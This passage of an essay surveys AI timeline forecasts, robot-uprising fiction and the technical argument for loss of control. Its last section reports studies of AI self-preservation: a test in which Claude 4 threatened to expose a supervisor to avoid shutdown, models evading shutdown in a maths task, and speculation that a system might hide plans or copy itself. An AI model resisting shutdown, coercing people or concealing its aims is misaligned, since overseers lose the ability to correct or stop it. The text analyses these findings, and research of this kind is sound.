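Adamczewski found that news reports have mostly chosen the earlier of the two dates. He instead combined the questions, taking the median of respondents' curves rather than the mean, and got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This avoids choosing whichever answer one prefers. But if the FAOL answers are late because people misread the question, including them adds that mistake to the result. I would not treat 2073 as a better estimate than 2042 or 2098, and Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in combining the questions.

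The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 results "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". That is fair, but the contradictions cast more doubt on the predicted dates than on the trend, because the wording of the questions should affect answers in roughly the same way each time. The predicted date for full automation of labor (FAOL) has also moved closer, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

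### Who answers, and who doesn't

In 2024, 10% of the people invited replied, down from 15% in 2023. A low response rate matters if the people who reply have different opinions from those who don't. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitations mention only "the future of AI progress", that respondents are paid, and that 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end.

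The biases that AI Impacts could measure would make the published dates slightly too late. People who took their first degree in Asia were 16% less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the other respondents. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because their employers publish less than they used to. Grace regards the forecasts as rough estimates.

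Researchers at these companies seem to expect faster progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at companies, but 20 of the 25 interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

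*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of surveyed Anthropic staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then, while only 5% of American workers say the same about their own.

Anthropic's employees chose to work there, and many will profit if they are right, but they also have more experience of what the models can do. Among American adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Some of this gap must come from differences in the work, since AI is unusually good at programming. Even if the staff are right about their own jobs, they could therefore be wrong about other people's.

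The Cybernews poll of October 2026 produced much earlier dates than the AI Impacts survey. Playtech reports that 19.4% of respondents expected AGI in three to five years. In total, 66% thought AGI already existed or would come within five years, and only 3.9% considered it impossible. The poll was small and its definition of AGI was less demanding than HLMI, so it is weak evidence that researchers have changed their minds since 2024.

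Some people who think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough may also expect it soon. In the poll, 66% expect AGI within five years or think it already exists, and 52.4% think it takes a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must believe both. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon.

### Forecasting panels and platforms

AI researchers know the technology, but few have practice at forecasting. Superforecasters do, and have an excellent record of predicting political and economic events in tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, regularly surveys both, along with members of the public, in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its latest figures for AGI come from a survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

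Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must be able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, with performance in 2025 as the standard. And running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote on the same page describes the definition differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, which is a higher standard.)

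The panel forecast whether more than half of its members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, when. It did not directly forecast when the system would exist. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement. If agreement happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

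Headlines tend to omit the assumption that the event will happen this century, which makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. An 80% chance of it happening this century, and a 50% chance of it happening by 2050 if it does, give a 40% chance by 2050. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), so the date is around 2057. This estimate is rough, because the two medians may come from different people. The panel might also take some time to agree that such a machine exists, given how much people already argue about whether GPT-6 Astra counts.

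The panel's experts gave a date of 2050 for AGI, while AI Impacts' researchers gave 2042 for HLMI, which seems harder to build. HLMI has to do physical work and be cheaper than people, but the panel's AGI doesn't have to do physical work such as plumbing and can cost five times as much as a person. The panel gave the later date even though it had seen sixteen more months of progress. The definitions can't explain this, so the difference must come from the people asked or from how the organisers put the question.

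Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, has much earlier dates. In February 2026 its forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2020 the median forecast had been 50 years away. But the 2029 and 2033 dates were each two years later than they had been a year before, so the 50% date had gone from about six years away to seven while AI was improving quickly. By late July 2026, the site's 50% date had moved slightly earlier, to October 2032.

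Metaculus's four-part definition includes skill with a robot, and disappointing progress in robotics could therefore delay the date even if office work were about to be automated. 80,000 Hours points out that the definition is also too lenient in some ways, because it doesn't require the system to work on its own for long periods or have new scientific ideas. Participants choose to take part, so they are probably more interested in AI than most good forecasters.

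Two other groups of superforecasters used the same definition, so they can be compared more fairly. In 2022, before ChatGPT, 33 superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by about 2048. In 2023 a team called Samotsvety, which had an outstanding record and had studied AI more closely, gave it about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT probably explains part of the difference, since Samotsvety's dates had been considerably later in 2022. The first group had also made forecasts about training computation that soon proved wrong. When two groups are equally skilled, we evidently can't use their good records on elections and wars to decide which to believe about AGI.

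### What company heads say

The heads of AI companies give the earliest dates, usually without a probability or a precise definition. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025 and at around 2030 in May 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In October 2026 he said it was two to three years away.

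| When he said it | Distance or date given | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030–2035 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | About 2030 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028–2029 |

Hassabis, at least, now expects the breakthrough sooner than he did. In ten months, the middle of his range went from seven and a half years away to two and a half. He attributes part of this change to progress with agents, programs that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. But he has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. That is a respectable aim, but it makes his dates harder to treat purely as forecasts.

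Other company heads have given similar dates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that what he calls "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a target rather than a forecast. Such a system would be narrower than AGI, but it might be enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

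All of these companies raise money from investors who hope the dates are right, and people who expected AGI to take a century would be unlikely to found an AI company. 80,000 Hours still gives the company heads' opinions some weight, because they see new models before anyone else does and have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

Some well-known researchers reject the dates. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they learn from text instead of learning how the physical world works. He also has a commercial interest, since he founded a company to develop an alternative. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He expected it to take that long to fix the faults of current agents, including their inability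 to keep learning from experience.

Hassabis names much the same faults. In an April 2026 interview, he listed continuous learning, memory and unreliable reasoning as problems researchers still had to solve. His dates weren't far from Karpathy's either. In October 2025 Karpathy estimated ten years, which is the late end of the range Hassabis gave that December. An optimist like Hassabis and a sceptic like Karpathy differ mostly in how long they think these problems will take, and nobody has a good method for estimating that.

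### How recent forecasts have scored

Many forecasts made since 2020 are about particular tests and tasks, and a good number of those can already be checked. On the whole, AI progressed faster than forecast. For example, AI researchers predicted in 2022 that AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

The fullest comparison is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, checked his own and other people's forecasts against 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts did somewhat better, and company heads were a little too optimistic.

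| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most of the panel: share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

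Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panellist did worse. He says he made two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often predicted a rate halfway between the old and the new, but the new rate continued. He also expected test scores to rise by a fixed number of points. The same amount of progress that takes a model from 2% to 4% may next take it to 8%, not 6%, so models can soon do well on a test they now almost entirely fail.

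The panel's forecasts of task horizons went out of date even faster. In the spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict the longest task horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the increase expected by the end of the year had appeared within three weeks of the survey opening.

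The largest error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians may need years to confirm it, but if it holds up, the estimate was 28 years too late. The previous survey's estimate was about 2050, so researchers' estimates may have been moving in the wrong direction. Todd had given the milestone only a 7% chance of being reached by the end of 2027.

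In July 2025, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict the advance in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Company heads did much worse on another scorecard. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had reached verdicts on five prominent predictions by September 2026. It judged only one correct, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code, OpenAI head Sam Altman's promise that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of that year.

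These results are compatible with Todd's because the ledger records only whether a prediction met its deadline, while Todd looks at how late it was. He finds that things company heads expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Amodei's prediction fits that fairly well, at least within his own company, where Claude was writing 80% of the code by May 2026, but Musk's doesn't. The ledger also includes only the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and five are too few to support a percentage.

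*AI 2027*, by a small American forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is a month-by-month scenario starting in April 2025 in which AI overtakes people in 2027. It has been more accurate than one might expect from such a dramatic document. The group's own grading, which Todd cites, found that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Its revenue forecast was even too low, with the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion.

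If events continued at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, what the scenario describes for the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. But the later part of the scenario depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research, and accuracy over the first eighteen months is weak evidence that this will happen. AI 2027 also never claimed that 2027 was more likely than not. It described the most likely single year, which can come well before the median if there is a long tail of later possibilities. Eli Lifland, a co-author and a leading member of Samotsvety, took part in a forecast that gave superhuman programmers only about a 25% chance of arriving in 2027.

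We can't tell directly from these scores who is right about human-level AI. Musk's prediction has failed, but almost every other date that researchers, panels and company heads have given since 2020 is still in the future. Forecasters who underestimated progress on mathematics and programming tests may be underestimating progress toward AGI for the same reasons, and Todd's results make that more likely. But such tests mostly have answers that a computer can check, and the same forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

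The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists have changed their overall expectations only slightly. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is the credit card, 8 is electricity and 9 is agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, whose forecasts had been furthest behind, moved almost twice as far, but the typical panellist still expects an impact like electricity's.

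## The robot uprising in fiction

Robot uprising stories follow at least four plots, though people often talk about them as one, in which machines turn on their makers out of malice. In one plot, machines that work as slaves revolt as human slaves would. In another, a government gives a computer command of its weapons and then can't switch it off. In a third, machines obey their instructions so thoroughly that people lose their freedom, and in a fourth, a captive machine tricks a person into letting it out. The trouble comes from a different mistake in each plot. Making machines less like people might prevent a slave revolt, but it would not stop a machine that obeys too well.

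Stories of intelligent machines are much older than these plots. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) begins with the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus has golden maidservants who think, speak and do as he wants. Medieval legend credited the scholar Roger Bacon with a bronze head that could answer any question. Such tales end badly for the head, which is smashed, sometimes by people who distrust it. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) supplied the idea of a creature that turns on its maker, although hers was made of flesh.

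### Successors and slaves

*Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in the Christchurch newspaper The Press in June 1863, applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machines. Its author was Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist. He treated the lever as the ancestor of all machinery and the pocket watch as a smaller descendant of the thirteenth-century clock. In his account, people took the place of natural selection by building more of the machines they found useful. Butler concluded that people were creating their own successors, and that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

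The machines in Butler's letter do not rebel. He expected them to treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. He still urges humans to destroy every machine at once, and says that if they reply that this is impossible, their servitude has already begun. The letter is partly a joke, but it contributed the serious idea that people could lose control gradually and without a fight, by coming to depend on machines. In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country has destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

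The Czech writer Karel Čapek added the revolt in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a 1920 play published in English in 1923. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. A factory makes the robots from artificial living matter rather than metal, and leaves out everything a worker doesn't need, such as happiness or a wish to play the piano. Its manager explains that the best worker is the cheapest one. AI Impacts now uses a similar standard when it asks researchers to forecast when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

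The revolt has several causes, and the robots' resentment is only one of them:

1. Workers in America smash the robots that have taken their jobs, and people give the robots guns to defend themselves.
2. Governments buy robots as soldiers and use them in many wars, until robots far outnumber people.
3. Helena, the manager's wife, wants the robots to be more like humans, so the factory's head of physiology secretly changes the formula for a few hundred of them.
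4. One of these, Radius, announces that he wants to be "master over people". The altered robots become ringleaders, and the rest follow.

By then, people have stopped having children. Universities petition the company to make fewer robots, but the shareholders refuse, governments want stronger armies, and manufacturers keep ordering more robots. When Helena asks whether anyone has demanded a complete halt, the physiologist replies that nobody has the courage. The robots kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. They discover that they can't reproduce because Helena has burned the formula.

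People generally remember the rebellion in *R.U.R.* but forget most of what caused it. The change to the formula gave the robots their wish to rule, but a few hundred discontented workers could hardly have destroyed mankind without the arms sales. Čapek blames buyers and shareholders at least as much as the scientists.

### Obedience carried too far

By the 1940s, the American writer Isaac Asimov was tired of robots that destroyed their makers. He called the fear behind such plots the "Frankenstein complex" and thought engineers would build safeguards into robots, as they do into other dangerous tools. His own robots follow three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must also protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two laws.

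Most of Asimov's robot plots come from his Three Laws of Robotics producing something nobody intended. In "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury casually tell a robot to fetch selenium from a pool with danger nearby. Because the robot was expensive, its makers have strengthened the law that requires it to protect itself. Close to the pool, that law outweighs the weak order, but farther away the order outweighs the law, so the robot circles at the distance where the two balance. It stops only when one of the men puts himself in danger, because the first law, which forbids letting a human come to harm, overrides both.

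People have nevertheless come to see the laws as a safety proposal. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal, a scholar of AI in literature, calls them a storytelling device and finds it "slightly terrifying" that a US Navy report referred to them. She is right about their purpose, since a writer who needs a new malfunction every month wants laws that sound complete but have gaps.

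In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), humanoid robots take away people's freedom by following their one directive, to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They arrive in a small American town and offer their services free. Then they stop people from driving or using sharp tools because both are dangerous. They perform brain surgery on people who are unhappy about this, because they consider unhappiness a harm too. Their inventor built them to prevent war and protected the directive against tampering, so he can't undo it when he changes his mind. They operate on him too, which leaves him content.

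Williamson's humanoids never rebel. They follow their inventor's instructions, and disaster results because he told them to prevent harm without saying how much of it people should be free to risk. Asimov used a similar premise in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which computers that manage the world economy quietly push their opponents out of influential jobs for humanity's good. One of his characters finds this wonderful. The two stories differ more on whether people should mind such machines than on what the machines would do.

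### Command systems that stay on

Cold War fiction put computers in charge of nuclear missiles. D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), begins with the American president handing control of the nuclear arsenal to a computer. The computer cannot panic or be bribed, and its designers have sealed it inside a mountain to protect it from sabotage. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link. When the two governments cut the link, the computers fire missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus then takes control of the world to prevent war, which was roughly its original purpose.

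Jones added the idea that careful engineering could create the trap. A deterrent is more convincing if the enemy can't switch it off, but the defences that keep the enemy out also keep out the owners. Colossus needs only a goal and the means to enforce it, without any pride or hatred.

HAL 9000, the computer that controls the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills four of the five crew members. It reports a fault that the astronauts can't find, learns by reading their lips that they may disconnect it, and attacks them before they can. The film leaves HAL's motive open, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel, written alongside it, explains that HAL had orders to hide the mission's purpose from the two astronauts who were awake, which conflicted with its design to report information accurately. HAL's story combines three of the plots, since contradictory instructions lead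 it to deceive people and then to resist being switched off. Unlike Colossus, HAL loses, because the surviving astronaut can reach and unplug its memory.

In *The Terminator* (1984), an American defence network called Skynet becomes intelligent, decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that its operators had tried to switch it off. Skynet owes more to Colossus, another missile system that slips out of control, than to the internet. Cave and Dihal connect it with the rise of the internet, but few members of the public had heard of the internet in 1984. The film's lasting addition was the image of an abstract command system as a muscular metal skeleton with a gun. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, based on four workshops with more than 150 experts in 2017 and 2018, found that many British news outlets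 used that image even for articles about AI safety.

### The captive who lies

Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014) confines the robot uprising to one remote house. Nathan, the head of a technology company, invites a young programmer called Caleb there to judge whether a robot, Ava, is conscious. Unlike the interrogator in Turing's game, Caleb knows from the start that she is a machine. Ava persuades him that she cares for him and that Nathan will destroy her, and he reprograms the doors to let her out. Nathan then reveals that the real test was whether she could use Caleb to escape. Ava kills Nathan with another robot's help and escapes, leaving Caleb locked inside.

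In *Ex Machina*, Nathan's locks work well enough until someone with access wants to open them, so Ava needs to convince only one man. She is also a slave in revolt if she has feelings, but Garland never settles whether she does. Her conduct would make sense either way, because she has to get out before she can do anything else she might want.

The Royal Society makes a different criticism of the film. Nathan chooses Caleb to judge a female robot's intelligence because Caleb will be attracted to her, which the Society regards as typical of how films sexualise machines. This is a fair description of Nathan, but Garland makes the choice part of the trick, since Caleb's attraction corrupts his judgement.

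### Four hopes and four fears

Cave and Dihal describe *R.U.R.*, HAL, Skynet, Ava and the intelligent machines of *The Matrix* (1999) as one persistent story of rebellion. They trace it to people's contradictory wish to create beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". This contradiction explains Čapek's robots very well, and probably Ava. It doesn't fit Colossus, whose makers deliberately put it in command, or Williamson's humanoids, who are glad to serve.

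In 2019, Cave and Dihal published a broader classification of English-language Western stories about AI. They identified four hopes and paired each with a feared outcome that the same technology could bring about. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal then turned these eight hopes and fears into short statements and, in a survey of 1,078 British adults, asked which statements people had come across in the media or in conversation.

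| Hope | Had heard of it | Paired fear | Had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease: machines do our chores | 53% | Obsolescence: nobody needs us | 55% |
| Dominance: AI gives us stronger weapons | 30% | Uprising: machines become more powerful than us | 44% |
| Gratification: AI is the perfect friend | 16% | Alienation: we prefer machines to people | 20% |
| Immortality: AI medicine lets us live forever | 19% | Inhumanity: we become more machine than human | 13% |

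In this scheme, an uprising occurs when the power that people hoped to use against others turns on them. Colossus and Skynet are clear examples. But the robots of *R.U.R.* began as cheap labour, which belongs under ease, and Nathan's robots serve him partly for gratification. An uprising can apparently arise from several of the hopes, so pairing it with dominance alone fits the military stories better than the others.

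People had heard of each hope about as often as the fear paired with it, which Cave and colleagues see as some support for the pairs. This is weak evidence, because immortality, at 19%, is closer to alienation than to its paired fear, and the gap between dominance and uprising is the largest of the four. The statement for uprising also referred only to computers becoming "more powerful than us", which would cover Butler's kindly masters as well as Skynet, so the 44% can't be read as the share of people who had heard about a violent revolt.

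Loss of control is a better candidate for the stories' common theme. The Royal Society describes an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI. It also gives some practical reasons why the fearful versions dominate. Stories need conflict, and a world in which nothing goes wrong is dull. Film studios also prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes, which helps explain why the Terminator series was about to get a sixth film.

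### Forecasters who read and wrote the stories

Some of the people who first predicted when intelligent machines would arrive knew these stories well, and a few helped to write them. Turing is the earliest clear case. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, quotes Turing's mother, who recalled that he was particularly fond of Butler's *Erewhon* in his late teens and that it possibly set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. Turing listed the book's chapters on machines in the bibliography of his 1950 paper. His friend and literary executor, Nicholas Furbank, had published a biography of Butler in 1948.

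In a 1951 talk for BBC radio, Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". Butler had relied on a slow evolution in which people bred the machines, but Turing argued that once machines could think at all, they would soon overtake us, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. In another broadcast that year, he suggested that we might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, though we would still feel humbled. He said only that the danger, if it came, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

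How seriously Turing meant this is open to dispute. Gonçalves reads the remarks as satire aimed at intellectuals who feared for their status, but thinks that Turing sincerely believed such machines were possible. These views are compatible, since a joke about professors losing their jobs to a machine is funnier if the machine might really exist. Oxford University Press (2018) quotes British newspaper reports from Turing's time which warned that people might become extinct as "victims of their own brain products", and one that described a prototype of his ACE computer as nearly as frightening as the atom bomb.

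I. J. Good openly borrowed from fiction. In his paper on the intelligence explosion, he sets the condition that the machine must be docile, then remarks that hardly anyone outside science fiction makes this point and that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

Kubrick consulted both Good and Marvin Minsky about *2001*. Clarke's novel credits them by name with a discovery in the 1980s that allowed engineers to grow artificial brains like HAL's. In the film, HAL becomes operational in 1992, roughly in line with the dates Good and Minsky were then giving in print for such machines. Minsky later co-wrote the novel *The Turing Option* (1992) with Harry Harrison.

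Vernor Vinge wrote both science fiction and predictions about machine intelligence. In his novella *True Names* (1981), a mysterious villain turns out to be a government security program that grew more capable after its makers abandoned it. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), travellers to the future find that almost all of humanity has vanished, and some of them suspect a singularity. In his 1993 essay, which predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, he explains that science fiction writers were among the first to feel the problem, because they tried to write specific stories about future technology and couldn't see past a certain point.

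These links show that forecasters and fiction writers exchanged ideas, but they don't show that the forecasts came from the fiction. Good's argument about machines designing better machines doesn't depend on any story, and neither does Moravec's arithmetic about the brain. Fiction's influence is easier to see in what the forecasters expected to happen once machines exceeded human intelligence, where Turing referred to Butler and Good referred to the science fiction of his day.

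### Japanese and Indian robots

According to the Royal Society, Japanese stories also tend to give AI a body, but more often treat it as a friend or tool than as a servant. Its main examples are three characters from Japanese comics. Astro Boy, the hero of a series that ran from 1952 to 1968, is a friendly robot child. Tetsujin-28, from 1956, is a giant robot that acts only by remote control, so the danger comes from whoever holds the controls. The best known of the three is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat who helps a schoolboy out of trouble. The Royal Society presents him as Japan's counterpart to the Terminator.

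Astro Boy's origin resembles a European legend about the philosopher René Descartes. In the legend, which Cave and Dihal consider probably apocryphal, Descartes had a clockwork copy made of his dead daughter, and horrified sailors threw it into the sea. Astro Boy's inventor also builds a robot to replace a dead child, but he rejects it because it doesn't grow. A kinder scientist takes the robot in, and it becomes a hero.

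Japanese audiences get robot uprisings too, so the contrast is one of emphasis. In the film *Doraemon: Nobita and the Steel Troops* (1986), a robot army invades Earth to enslave humans, and Doraemon helps to fight it. Explanations of the difference are also weak. The Royal Society suggests that Western fears of rule by a cleverer machine may reflect the history of colonialism, when colonizers justified conquest by claiming superior intelligence. But Japan had an empire too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

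"Anukul" (1976), a well-known Indian story by the Bengali writer and film director Satyajit Ray, sets a robot's violence inside a household. A man hires a robot servant on the understanding that nobody may hit it. When his uncle hits it, the robot kills the uncle with an electric shock. The employer inherits a fortune, and the robot goes on working for him. Like *R.U.R.*, the story has a mistreated robot servant, but there is no wider revolt and only the uncle is punished.

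The Tamil film *Enthiran* (2010) comes closer to the Terminator. A scientist gives his robot, Chitti, human emotions, and it falls in love with his fiancée. The scientist dismantles it in anger, but a rival rebuilds it with a chip that makes it destructive, and it builds an army of copies. The scientist eventually removes the chip. Chitti then gives evidence that clears him in court and takes itself apart on the judge's orders. A Western film would more likely have ended with an explosion. Still, two works can't represent a country that makes films in dozens of languages, and in 2018 the Royal Society listed comparisons between cultures as research mostly still to be done.

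## The uprising story and the technical argument for loss of control

Uprising stories show machines turning on people, but they give little reason to think that real machines would. The technical argument for loss of control tries to supply the reasons. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that pursues goals they did not intend. Philosophers and computer scientists have written several versions of the argument, and most share four premises:

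1. Capable AI systems will pursue goals.
2. Training may give them goals that nobody intended.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that has plenty of resources and stays switched on.
4. A system more capable than its overseers could get the resources and stay on against their wishes.

If all four are true, a system could take power from people without any malice, because they were in its way.

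### Goals nobody intended

The first premise is about agents, which pursue goals in a way that a calculator does not. Companies have strong incentives to build AI that works towards an outcome, because customers would rather hand over a whole project than approve every step. The philosopher David Thorstad, a careful critic of the argument, notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that artificial agents may not have goals in the sense that theories of rational choice assume. A language model can act like a determined programmer in one conversation and a relaxed poet in the next. But a chess program can beat a person whether or not it wants anything, and the argument only requires a system that steers towards some outcome for long enough to do damage, even if it has no permanent goal.

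Training can go wrong in two main ways, and Thorstad gives examples of both. In reward misspecification, the designers reward something that differs from what they want. One simulated agent was rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the system learns a different goal that fits the training equally well. Another agent had learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

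Thorstad's main objection is that these were very simple systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours so it can test drugs faster. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an already old OpenAI model, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. Models trained on most of human writing learn that nobody wants a cure on those terms. Some unintended goals will survive training, but they may be trivial. For example, a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no cause for concern.

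One reply is that a system can understand what people want without wanting it too, as con men do with their victims. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of what it would do several days into a difficult task, if its training had rewarded success. Still, Thorstad is right that nobody has demonstrated misalignment as severe as the argument requires, where a system cares so little about people that it would accept their permanent loss of power.

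### Resources and the off switch

The third premise is called instrumental convergence. A system trying to prove a theorem can't do it while switched off, and can probably do it faster with more computers. The same is true of a system trying to cure malaria or sell shoes. Bostrom therefore expected capable agents to converge on a few intermediate goals, including self-preservation and acquiring resources, whatever their final goals.

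Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed this idea mathematically in 2021. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can reach 99 outcomes by staying on and one by shutting down. If each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, it will prefer shutdown only 1% of the time. Their theorem is more general, but it also works by counting the goals that favour keeping options open.

Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" outcome with 1,000 harmless ones, such as counting different numbers of sheep. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave. By the same counting, about 91% of agents (1,000 out of 1,099) would now choose to count sheep for ever, and engineers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. A defender might reasonably reply that a clever agent would see that the sheep outcomes are much alike, but that would mean the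 number of outcomes was a poor guide to behaviour in the first place.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues, without counting goals, that any agent whose goal takes a month of work has some reason to avoid shutdown, because being shut down after a week would leave less of the goal achieved. The paper acknowledges that this is "an incentive, not a prediction", because the argument doesn't establish how strong that reason is compared with everything else the agent cares about.

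The argument depends most on how strong the incentive is. Thorstad observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Far fewer people rob banks than want money, and even fewer try to take over the world. To conclude that AI will seize power because power is useful, one must also show that the AI lacks the values that restrain people, so the third premise depends heavily on the second.

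The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) takes a middle position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may have limited use for prediction, since we often can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. No such agent exists, which makes the argument hard to test.

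Researchers have run experiments on weaker systems. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic published in 2025, its model Claude 4 read emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines a larger study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time, but clearer instructions made a big difference:

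| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown requests | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The models had apparently treated shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the problems. The third premise predicts this, but the incentive was weak enough that a clearly worded request outweighed it. Thorstad adds that this was one study of one task, in which refusing to shut down did no serious harm, so it is weak evidence about what a system would do if a catastrophe were at stake.

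### Could people switch it off?

One objection to the fourth premise is that people can switch off a computer that misbehaves. The usual reply is that they must notice the problem first, and a capable system with a reason to stay on also has a reason to hide its plans. It might copy itself elsewhere. People may also have come to depend on it as they do on the electricity grid, so that switching it off would itself be a disaster.

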